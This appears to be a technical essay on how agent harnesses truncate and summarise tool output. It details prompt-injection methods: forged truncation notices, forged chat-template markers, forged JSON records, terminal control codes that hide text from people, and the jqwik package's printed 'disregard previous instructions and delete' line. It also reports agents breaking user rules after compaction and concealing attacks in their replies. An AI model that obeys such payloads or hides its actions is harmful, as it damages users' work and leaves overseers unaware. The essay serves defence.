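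Format can also determine what the harness keeps. ToolRegistry's *result management* describes a library that checks whether a result is valid JSON. If it is, the library removes parts of the structure and records how much it left out. Otherwise, it keeps only the beginning of the text, or the beginning and the end. An attacker who controls a web service could choose between these methods by returning the same words as JSON or as plain text.

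### Quotations without their context

A payload can also appear in a view even when nobody tried to attack the agent. For example, a security team might write a 100,000-character report on a phishing campaign. Its appendix begins with a 120-character sentence warning that the messages below come from the attackers and that nobody should act on them. The report then ends with twenty of these messages, each 500 characters long.

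If a harness keeps only the last 5,000 characters, the model sees the final ten messages but not the sentence that introduces them. Some of the messages will be requests addressed to the reader, in the urgent tone typical of phishing. Head-and-tail truncation would also keep the opening of the report, and the model might infer from it what the messages are, but the introductory sentence would still be missing.

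If the introductory sentence begins at offset q and a quoted message at offset a, the model receives the whole message without the complete sentence whenever the tail begins between them:

q < n − t ≤ a

Such a cut can fall in a − q places. There are 120 for the first message, which directly follows the sentence, and 9,620 for the twentieth. A single warning before a long list therefore gives the later items little protection against a tail cut. An explanation that comes after a quotation is instead vulnerable to head-only truncation, which can keep the quotation and drop the explanation.

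This may or may not count as prompt injection, since the security team attacked nobody and the phishers wrote for human readers rather than an agent. The full report gives the model a good reason to treat the messages as evidence. But the tail would be identical if an attacker had placed those ten messages there as instructions, so the only safe policy for a model that sees just the tail is not to follow them.

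An attacker could write a document that quotes an instruction as an example of what not to do, and arrange the text so that the harness drops the explanation. A person who reads the whole document would see a harmless quotation.

Other context is just as easy to lose, such as a heading that marks the commands below it as obsolete, or a speaker's name that appears only at the start of a long chat message. Searching a stored file can also separate a line from its context. Strands Agents returns five lines around each match by default, so a warning six lines above a matching command would be missing. Email programs that mark every quoted line avoid much of this problem, because each line can be recognized as a quotation on its own.

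## Notices and labels that tool output can imitate

When a harness leaves out part of a tool output, it usually inserts an elision notice to show that something is missing. The notice is an in-band label, a marker of role or structure written in the same text as the content it marks. Other in-band labels include the path of a saved file, the tags that some harnesses put around a web page, and the field names in a JSON result. A tool that can print any text can imitate these labels.

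Deep Agents replaces a large tool result with a detailed message. In LangChain's version from March 2026, the message includes the file path, advice on reading the file, the name of a particular file-reading tool, the settings that return the first 100 lines, and a description of the line that stands for omitted text. The preview is in the same string.

The model receives a genuine instruction from the harness inside a tool result and has to follow it to see the rest of the data. The description of the omission line also fits every line of that form in the preview, so it doesn't distinguish lines the harness inserted from lines the tool printed.

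The genuine message at least comes before the preview. But the harness adds no message to an output short enough to keep whole, so an attacker who keeps the output short can supply the only notice the model sees.

### False omissions and false locations

An imitated notice or label could make the model act as if the harness had left something out, the missing part were in a place the attacker chose, or the tool output had ended and someone else were speaking. Researchers have tested false changes of speaker on many models. The effects of a false omission notice or file path are mostly inferred, and no published experiment appears to measure either directly.

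A fake truncation notice could make missing evidence look as if it had only been cut from the output. Suppose a short build log contains no test results because the tests never ran. A package could print an imitation of the harness's truncation notice, with a count of 400 omitted lines, just before the success message. The model might assume the test results were in those lines and accept the build as sound.

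Tool output can imitate a truncation notice even when the notice is structured data. According to ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*, when the library shortens a JSON object, it adds an entry to the object with a count of what it removed. If the object already has an entry of that name, the library chooses another name for its own. This preserves the tool's data, but the model may then see two counts, one of them from the tool. If the object is short enough to pass unchanged, the model sees only the tool's count.

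A false location could do more damage, because the model may open an attacker's file or web page and read a second, longer payload there. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing LLM applications, includes a similar attack in its vulnerability database. The planted text presents the content as only a cached preview and then covers how to retrieve it. The example doesn't show how often the attack works.

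*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence from experiments with browsing agents that receive a web page as a list of elements with numbered identifiers. To click a button, the model passes the button's identifier to the harness. An attacker can write a product review containing a line in the same format as the list. The line describes a button for reading more, but uses the identifier of the page's "Buy Now" button. A model that tries to load more reviews with it buys the product instead.

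In tests on single model calls, this attack succeeded 33.3% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and every time with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. A file path is also an identifier that the model copies from text into a tool call, so a false path might work the same way.

### Forged chat markers

Before a model processes a conversation, software uses a chat template to convert it into a single sequence of tokens. The template adds markers that show where each message begins and whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. An attacker can write similar markers into a web page or an email, so that the tool output seems to end and a message from the user or the system seems to begin.

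In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared plain-text payloads with payloads wrapped in the target model's own markers. The wrapped payloads had an attention-grabbing opening in a forged system message and the malicious request in a forged user message. They tested both kinds on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. The table gives the attack success rates for six open-weight models, whose templates are public.

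| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
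| Mean | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

Forged markers raised the attack's success rate only slightly against Grok-2 on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because its template separates roles only weakly. They also tried a forged seven-turn conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to the request. On InjecAgent, this succeeded 52.3% of the time on average with forged markers and 7.7% with the roles written as plain words. Such a conversation is longer than a single request, so truncation is more likely to remove part of it. If it remains intact, a later summary of the history might repeat the forged turns as the user's own words.

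An attacker may not know a commercial model's template. Chang and colleagues therefore wrapped payloads for GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the markers of open-weight models. With Qwen's markers, the mean success rate rose from 4.4% to 29.6% on InjecAgent and from 7.6% to 23.5% on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, however, five of the seven sets of markers made the attack on Gemini less successful than it was in plain text.

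A harness could remove known markers from tool output, but an attacker can misspell them. When Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in the markers, the attack still succeeded more often than a plain-text attack on all three models they tested.

### The same marker as different tokens

The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, can encode a forged marker either as the single reserved token that the template uses or as several ordinary tokens. The text in a log is identical either way. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the difference on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker tries to trigger a harmful tool call.

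| Model | Roles in plain words | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 85.0% |

Spelling out a marker also makes the prompt longer, and the added length might itself affect the model. To check this, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved markers and split ordinary words to add the same number of tokens. The success rate barely changed, so on three of the four models the attack worked mostly because of the reserved token. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat this token as the start of a new message because, in the later stages of training, it appears only at real message boundaries.

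Qwen3-8B instead recognised the forged message largely from its text, and reasoning helped it do so. When the experimenters suppressed the reasoning the model normally writes before acting, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%.

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the tokenizer and can stop tool output from producing reserved tokens, but this protection has gaps. Zhan and colleagues found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving models, passed markers in tool results to the model as reserved tokens. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers prevents this, but only for tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Among the 400 most downloaded chat models, 33 of 67 distinct configurations left out markers used for tool calls and tool results.

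An attacker can also adapt to the protection. Zhan and colleagues searched more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers for each model and found some that brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of its rate without the protection. For three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar internal representation.

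*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models with imitation markers made of ordinary tokens. The tests combined these markers with text phrased like a user's request, and compared how often a model carried out a malicious task that came from a tool with how often it did so when the user requested the task directly. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% of the direct requests. The figures were 47.8% and 49.8% for GPT-5.4, and 22.0% and 34.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

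These results suggest that several current models treat a well-disguised payload as having about as much authority as a real user. But the experiment let the attacker insert any characters without escaping, which some real tools would not allow. It also compared the disguised payloads with direct requests rather than plain-text injections, so it doesn't show how much the markers contributed.

In a separate test, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a tool had produced a given snippet. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but false markers around random text fooled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content did little to protect it from false markers in Qwen's own format.

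An imitation may not need markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied attacks that use text written in the style of a model's own reasoning. Across 626 attempts, they measured how strongly the model's internal activations represented the text as its own reasoning. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group where this representation was weakest and 90% in the group where it was strongest.

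### Forged records and tool results

An attacker can also make text appear to come from another tool, or from another person quoted by the same tool. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a second comment, with the maintainer's name as its author and a malicious command as the fix.

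GitHub's tools can return the discussion as JSON, which escapes quotation marks inside a comment. A program that parses the JSON therefore reads the attacker's text as one comment, but a model may read it as two. In a wider test with JSON from email, calendars and other services, the attack produced a false value for the target field in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases across six models. It still succeeded 38.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

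Another attack forges a whole tool call and its result. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The attacker has written a description of the change that imitates the output of fetching the code, but shows harmless code. The agent reviews the harmless code and merges the real, malicious change. Choi and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The agents asked for approval before running commands, but they based their explanations on the forged data, so the action looked safe.

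A model that resists planted instructions can still be vulnerable to forged data. Against an agent running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. In a forged-data attack, the model continues with the user's task, so it has no unexpected instruction to reject.

Truncation may make forged records harder to recognise. If a harness keeps only the end of a JSON result, it can cut off the field name and opening quotation mark that show where the attacker's comment began. This follows from how JSON is written, but Choi and colleagues did not test it.

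### Metadata outside the text

A harness can keep its record of a truncation separate from the output text. ToolRegistry's result object has typed fields for the content, its original size, whether it was truncated, the path of the stored file and an identifier. A tool can put anything in the content field but can't set the truncation flag, so other software could use the flag to warn the user, or to reject a request for the rest of an output that the harness never shortened.

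ToolRegistry also keeps the file path out of the text the model receives. The model gets an opaque identifier of 128 random bits and passes it to a reading tool, which returns only results from the library's own store. An attacker who hasn't seen a stored result's identifier would have to guess it from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. But a forged notice could direct the model to a different tool, such as the shell or a browser, and the identifier doesn't protect against that.

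Random labels can also help when placed inside the text. Choi and colleagues added a random six-character suffix to every JSON field name and told the model to trust only fields with that suffix. In single calls, this reduced the attack success rate to 3.0% or less. In complete agents on AgentDojo, the reduction was smaller, from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as a transaction in an account history, which the agent included in the total without checking the suffix.

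Tool output can imitate metadata even when the metadata is kept outside the text, because the model still processes a sequence of tokens. When ToolRegistry shortens plain text, it adds a header above the text that gives the model the original size and, if it stored the full result, the identifier. A tool can print a header of the same form in its own output.

Reserved tokens partly address this problem. *LLMON* (2026), a proposed markup language for prompts, uses them for six elements of syntax, so data structure no longer depends on ordinary punctuation. They protect against imitation only if the tokenizer never produces them from tool output and the model relies on them. Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer transformer could find the true speaker by looking back to the role named after the last reserved token, but the models they tested did not do this reliably.

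Serving software knows which text is tool output, so it can instead check for attacks without relying on the model to interpret a label. Edelman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether the model treats each token as tool output. The software can then flag tool output that the model treats as coming from the user. The probe separated clean conversations from attacks almost perfectly in held-out tests. Asking the model who wrote the text also worked, until the attacker added an instruction to answer falsely.

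The probe detects only text that imitates another speaker. It would probably miss a forged elision notice, because genuine notices also appear inside tool output.

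## What the cut hides, and from whom

Text hidden from one reader of a tool output is often visible to another. Head-and-tail truncation keeps line 500 of the example build log from the model, but a developer can read it in the saved log. In other cases, the model receives text that a person watching the same command never sees.

A passage in a tool output is concealed from one reader relative to another if the second reader's view contains it and the first reader's does not. A payload missing from the model's view cannot direct the model, because the model acts on what it reads. People and scanners check what the model reads or does, so they can easily miss an attack that does not appear in their own view.

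### Four readers of one log

Suppose line 980 of the example log ends with control codes, which are characters that a terminal treats as commands instead of displaying. These codes erase the line. The harness gives the model the first and last 100 lines, and a scanner checks the same text.

| Reader | What the reader receives | Line 500 (tests never ran) | Line 980 (erased on a terminal) |
|---|---|---|---|
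| Model | Lines 1–100 and 901–1,000, as raw text | Hidden | Visible |
| User at a terminal | Every line as it scrolls past, after the terminal has carried out the codes | Visible for a moment | Hidden |
| Person reading the saved log | All 1,000 lines | Visible | Visible in most viewers |
| Scanner | Lines 1–100 and 901–1,000, as raw text | Hidden | Visible |

The model receives line 980 because the harness usually captures a command's output as characters without rendering them on a screen. In the user's terminal, the next line of output replaces the erased one, leaving no visible gap. Line 500 does appear there, but a 50-line window shows only lines 951–1,000 when the build ends, so the user would have to scroll back to find it.

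The person with the saved log can see the most, but only if they open it in an editor. If they print the file in a terminal, the codes take effect again and line 980 disappears. Even in an editor, they have to read 1,000 lines or know what to search for to find it.

When the output arrives, the scanner checks the same truncated text that the model receives. The model may later read more of the log, but that scan won't have covered the additional text.

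### A payload that arrives later

Suppose line 503, in the middle of the log, contains a payload. If the harness discards the middle, the payload never reaches the model. If the harness instead saves the full log to a file, the model is exposed to the payload only when it reads that part of the file.

The agent might run the build at step 3 and receive a handle with a preview of lines 1–66. At step 20, it requests 200 lines from offset 400 to check whether the tests ran. The log hasn't changed since step 3, but the harness now returns lines 401–600, which include the payload.

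By then, the payload also appears to come from a different source. At step 3 it was part of a build command's output, and at step 20 it is the result of the agent's own file-reading tool. A harness that treats build output as untrusted but local files as trusted would now apply the wrong rule, unless it recorded where the text came from when it stored the log.

If agents share a storage folder, as Pydantic allows, a second agent with wider permissions than the first could open the log days later. Strands Agents limits that delay by deleting results that go unused.

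Searching exposes the model to less text than reading whole pages does. If the model searches for the message on line 500 and receives five lines of context on each side, it sees a payload on line 503 but not one on line 520. The agent's choice of search therefore affects its exposure as much as the original cut does.

A simple formula gives the overall chance that the model receives the payload. If s is the chance that the payload survives the first cut, and r is the chance that the agent later reads the part containing a payload that did not, the total is:

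s + (1 − s) × r

Head-and-tail truncation keeps 200 lines of the example log, so a one-line payload at a random position has a 20% chance of surviving the cut. If the harness also stores the log and the agent reads all of it in half of its runs, the chance that the agent sees the payload rises to 60%. The value of r is invented for the example. The real value would depend on the agent and on how often its tasks give it a reason to read the stored log.

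Exposure can also be delayed when no file is stored. For example, after a failed command in Claude Code, Claude has to rerun the command to see the middle of the output, and the package that printed the payload the first time can print it again.

An agent that checks whether the tests ran will encounter the payload on line 503, while one that accepts the success message at the end of the log will not. Refusing to read stored output would avoid this exposure but leave the agent open to a different kind of error.

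### Misled without an instruction

Suppose a user asks the agent to run the tests and publish the package if they pass. The model again receives only the first and last 100 lines. These include the success message, which is accurate because the code did compile, but not line 500, so the agent publishes the package.

Every line the model received was true and none contained an instruction, so a filter that looks for injected instructions has nothing to detect. In the forged-record attacks that Choi and colleagues tested, by contrast, the attacker had to give the model a false statement.

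A better model could not have worked out the answer from the same view, because the view would be identical if line 500 showed that all the tests had passed. The only response that is right in both cases is that the view isn't enough to answer the question. An elision notice helps because the model can learn from it that 800 lines are missing, though not that one of them matters.

Showing the model more text does not always reduce the risk. With the same budget, head-only truncation would keep lines 1–200, which contain neither the success message nor the line about the tests. The model would see the build log stop partway and have an obvious reason to look further. Head-and-tail truncation keeps the success message but drops the line that qualifies it. A larger budget may not help, since even the Codex limit of 10,000 tokens leaves out line 500.

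The cut can also remove a warning. Suppose it removes line 700, which reports that a downloaded library failed its checksum test, which checks whether a file matches the publisher's copy. One of the last 100 lines lists the same library as installed. The prompt then shows that the library is available but not that the file may have been altered. The model might run the library many steps later, when nothing in the prompt would lead it back to the build log.

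The skipped tests and the failed checksum could be ordinary faults, hidden only because the log was long. An attacker who can add lines to the output can produce the same result by pushing an inconvenient line into the middle, and the model could not tell the two cases apart from the output it sees.

Many people who use an agent read only its reply, which the model writes from the truncated output. If the model never saw line 500 and reports a successful build, these users won't see the line either. They could still open the log, but the reply gives them no reason to.

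### The jqwik incident

Version 1.10.0 of jqwik, Johannes Link's property-based testing library for Java, appeared on the public package repository Maven Central on 25 May 2026. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), the release added seven lines to the code that runs tests. They print an instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code, followed by control codes that erase this text from a terminal.

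The sentence remains wherever software captures the output without carrying out the codes, including in automated build logs, the test panels of code editors and the tool outputs of coding agents. A person running the tests at a terminal would see an ordinary result, while an agent running them would receive the instruction.

Truncation would often have left the sentence in place. In the published sample output, it comes directly after the test counts and just before the results heading. That is near the end of a typical test run, so keeping only the last lines would preserve it.

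Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line two days after the release, once Dependabot, which proposes package updates, had suggested the new version. He decompiled the package, confirmed that it matched the published source and reported the line on the project's issue page.

Link's source code was public, and the method that printed the sentence was named `printMessageForCodingAgents`. The release notes strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents. Batllet complained that the notes gave this policy but not the technique, as quoted in a reader's comment on OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents*. After the report, Link added the full sentence to the notes, according to Creative Collaboration's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* (2026).

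The package's source was readable and only its output was hidden, whereas malicious packages usually hide what their code does from anyone who reads the source. Package scanners look for things like network calls, file changes and disguised code, so they had little to flag in a plain print statement. Provenance checks had nothing to flag either, because the legitimate maintainer had built and released the package in the normal way.

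*When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* (Crosley, 2026) summarises Batllet's account of his session, in which he used Claude Code with Opus 4.7. On the first test run, Claude pointed out the suspicious line to him and deleted nothing. It then traced the line to the method in the jqwik package and saved a note so later sessions would recognise it. This is one session with one model, and Crosley warns teams not to assume their own agents would behave the same way.

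It is unclear whether any agent obeyed the line. Playtech.ro's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul* reports second-hand, citing The Register, that several agents deleted files. The headline of Jacobs's *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* claims that the trick "almost worked", but the article describes only Claude ignoring it.

According to the user guide, the control codes were meant to keep the output readable for people. They also prevented a person at a terminal from seeing what their agent had just received. Batllet objected to the form of the message, not to the wish to keep agents away. Jacobs reports Batllet's argument that a deletion would harm the person whose work the agent destroyed. The instruction covered jqwik tests in general, including any the user had written.

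Link called the line "openly communicated resistance" in the issue thread. He later told reporters that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

By 29 May, he had released version 1.10.1. According to Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*, jqwik's website advised people to stop using 1.10.0. The new version prints a different message, which people can see by default. It tells AI agents that they must not use the library and should ignore all results from its tests.

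Slashdot and Crosley disagree about what a new setting, `jqwik.hideAntiAiClause`, does. Slashdot describes it as a way to turn the message off. Crosley says it only adds the erasing codes, so the message still reaches anything that captures the output. The setting's name fits Crosley's account better. If he is right, a developer who uses the setting to tidy up the terminal hides the message from people again, as version 1.10.0 did, while the agent still receives it.

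The new wording is milder, but an agent that followed it would still disregard real test results, including failures, and might report that the code was fine or that there was no evidence either way. The effect would be similar to that of the missing line 500, except that the model could see the evidence.

In 2022, the maintainers of es5-ext and several other JavaScript packages added anti-war banners for people to read in the console or the browser. *Protestware for coding agents* describes jqwik as apparently the first case of a package protest message aimed at a program, and points out that error messages, deprecation warnings and package descriptions reach agents in much the same way.

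### Hidden text in a document

A person and a model can also see different content in the same PDF, because the text that software extracts from the file may not match what appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with two versions of an algebra quiz. Both displayed the same five problems and an optional challenge, but the second also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem and several requests addressed to an AI.

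Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when given the altered quiz, and neither added a problem when given the ordinary one. Neither complied with a hidden request for a cryptographic signature or visibly answered a hidden question about which model it was.

The models apparently distinguished between hidden commands, which they declined, and hidden schoolwork, which they accepted as part of the task. With only one run for each model and version, the experiment can't show how common this is. Howard also could not observe how either assistant processed the file.

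Both answer sheets included a note that the sixth problem was not on the printed page. The user could therefore learn about the hidden text from the reply, even though the quiz looked normal.

### Attacks that the reply leaves out

An agent that has followed a payload may or may not mention it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often a successful attack leaves no trace in the agent's final reply. They call such an attack covert, and one that the reply discloses overt. Every successful attack counts as one or the other, so:

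attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

The tests used 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, across its banking, Slack, travel and office environments. GPT-4o judged each reply and labelled a successful attack as overt if the reply described an action outside the user's request, presented the attacker's task as an extra step, or mentioned something that only the payload had introduced, such as the attacker's email address. Lee and colleagues found good agreement between these labels and those from another model and from human reviewers.

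They first examined 2,087 successful attacks of existing types. In 70.9% of the overt cases, the agent went straight from the attacker's task to its reply. In 67.7% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before replying. They argue that this is because the reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent that changes a password and then finishes adding up the month's spending will usually report only the total.

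Lee and colleagues then designed a payload that steers the agent back to the user's task after the attack. The table compares this payload with the earlier attack that had the highest covert success rate, both tested with no defence in place.

| Model | Earlier attack, all successes | Earlier attack, covert | New attack, all successes | New attack, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
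| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

The new attack has a higher covert rate than the earlier one on all four models, but on three of them this is because it succeeds more often. The share of successes that were covert rose only on Llama, from 54% to 73%. On Qwen3-235B, it fell from 79% to 65%.

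A separate test gives stronger evidence that returning to the user's task hides the attack. The forged-marker attack of Chang and colleagues succeeded in 32.1% of trials on Llama, but covertly in only 2.6%. Lee and colleagues kept the attacker's task the same and added the part of their own payload that steers the agent back to the user's task. This raised total success only modestly, to 37.5%, but raised covert success to 26.3%.

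Defences reduced the number of successful attacks, but the remaining ones were not necessarily easier to notice. One of them, Task Shield, blocks tool calls that do not appear to serve the user's task. On Qwen3-235B, it cut the new attack's success rate from 55.4% to 11.2%, but 96% of the remaining successes were covert. Task Shield also raised the covert share on the other three models.

With a warning added to the prompt, Qwen3-235B disclosed the payload more often but still followed it. Covert success fell from 36.0% to 21.0%, while total success barely changed, at 56.9%. The covert share changed much less on the other three models.

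The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. Even when an attack succeeds overtly, a user who skims the reply may miss an unfamiliar account number. Lee and colleagues also assumed that the user makes a single request and sees only the final reply. Many coding agents also show their tool calls or ask for approval before they act, and the experiment did not test whether people notice an attack there.

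## What is lost when the history is summarised

The cases so far involve a harness shortening one tool output at a time. In a long session, the history eventually outgrows the context window. The harness then has to shorten the user's instructions and the agent's decisions as well as the tool outputs.

Suppose a user tells the agent at the start of a session never to publish the package without asking. Hundreds of tool calls later, the harness replaces the early history with a summary. If the summary covers the state of the build but omits the rule, the agent may publish without asking. If it presents a line from a web page as the user's approval, the agent may do something the user never asked for. Restoring the missing rule would not remove the false approval, so the two failures need different remedies.

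### From deletion to summaries

AWS's *Context window overflow*, an early account of the problem, describes the context window as a first-in, first-out buffer. Once it is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. In the article's example, a 20-token window begins with a system prompt that tells a bot to be helpful. A user then sends a long message telling the bot to be mischievous and call everyone a potato. This pushes out the system prompt, and the bot follows the user's text.

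Current services usually reject a prompt that is too long, so the harness has to remove some content before it calls the model. It normally keeps the system prompt, but if it deletes the oldest messages, the user's original instructions are among the first things removed.

Compaction replaces the older messages with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually do this when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window. The harness asks a model, normally the agent's own, to summarise the work so far. It then builds a new prompt from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep recent messages unchanged.

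Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses does the same. Leaving out any recent messages, the new history is:

H(next) = (system, p) · (user, c(H))

where p is the system prompt and c(H) is the summary of the older history. Before compaction, each message had its own role. Now a single user message covers what the user wrote, what the agent concluded and what the tools returned.

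A harness can avoid some of this loss by replacing only old tool outputs with placeholders. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which this method solved as many coding tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. The user's messages stay intact, but the history still grows, so a long enough session will also need a summary.

### Rules that disappear

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each scenario in Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, begins with a message stating a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless tasks then fill the history. Finally, the agent receives a request, and the usual way of fulfilling it would break the rule. A program checks the resulting tool call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company.

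Five of the nine tasks concern an organisation's own policies, including a $100 spending limit and an approved server region. The other four concern actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number.

Across seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full history was in the prompt. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes. When no rule had been stated, they did what it would have forbidden in 47% of episodes. Each of these results comes from 189 episodes, or 27 per model. The rest of the study's 1,323 episodes tested attacks and a defence.

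Whether agents violated the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether each compacted history still contained the rule. Agents violated it in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. The judging was imperfect, since three judges agreed in only 62% to 83% of cases, but a majority vote gave almost the same split.

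Chen also edited a summary directly. With GLM-5.1 as its model, the agent broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. GLM-5.1 had seemed immune to compaction only because it wrote good summaries. On the five company policies, it broke the rule in 7% of episodes when given its own summaries and in 53% when given summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

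The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. In a test of the company policies on three models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules in a standing user instruction, 45 for those in a memory entry and 33 for those in a tool output. It had no effect on rules in the system message, which the harness preserved. A company that runs an agent can put its policies in the system message, but users normally state their own rules in ordinary messages.

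Chen's summaries were deliberately short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows longer summaries may therefore lose fewer rules. But with an existing summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still broke the rule in 19 of 20 episodes and GLM-5.1 in 14 of 20.

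Salle and colleagues tested longer tasks with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, an agent has to recreate a program. It may not copy the program, use the internet or wrap the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. These figures count rules missing from the summaries, not agents that cheated.

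Meanwhile, the task scores of the two models with million-token windows hardly changed when compaction happened more often. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its code from disk, while the rules exist only in the history. A developer who judges a summariser by how many tasks the agent completes would therefore not notice that rules had been lost. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The user's ban on publishing without permission is an instruction of the first kind.

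*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on ConPACT, another benchmark, from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). Salle and colleagues point out that most of the models in that study were open-weight ones with smaller windows, and that the study simulated compaction by cutting histories off at 100,000 tokens. The rate depends on the model, the summary prompt and the type of rule, but in all three experiments, summaries often omitted rules.

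### Attacks on the summary and a defence

An attacker who controls text that a tool returns can try to make the summary omit a rule. Chen tested two such attacks. One adds a large amount of ordinary-looking text, so that the summary has less room for the rule. The other adds an instruction for the summariser to leave out the rule. The table shows the share of episodes in which agents broke the rule.

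| Model | No rule stated | Compaction, no attack | Compaction, added bulk | Compaction, instruction to summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
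| All | 47% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

On average, neither attack did more damage than ordinary compaction. The attacks made a difference mainly against GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose summaries otherwise kept the rules. They seem to have backfired against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Chen then tried several wordings of the instruction on three models, using only the five company policies. With the most effective wording for each model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash violated the policies in 100% of episodes, GLM-5.1 in 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 65%. The same long document without any instruction to the summariser had already produced violation rates of 85%, 40% and 40%, so the best wording added between 15 and 45 percentage points.

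In Chen's defence, Constraint Pinning, the harness extracts rules into a separate store that is not summarised. After every compaction, it copies them word for word into the prompt and checks that the new history still contains them. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models, with and without the two original attacks. Agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed. A warning that tool output is untrusted did not help, because it could not restore a rule that the summary had already dropped.

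Pinning works only for rules the harness can identify and quote. It also does not stop an attacker from claiming that a rule has changed. When recent tool output contained a fake operator notice cancelling the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of episodes. Adding a statement that tool output could not override the rules reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that a complete solution needs a trusted channel for the operator outside the text the model reads.

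### Rules that weaken while still in the prompt

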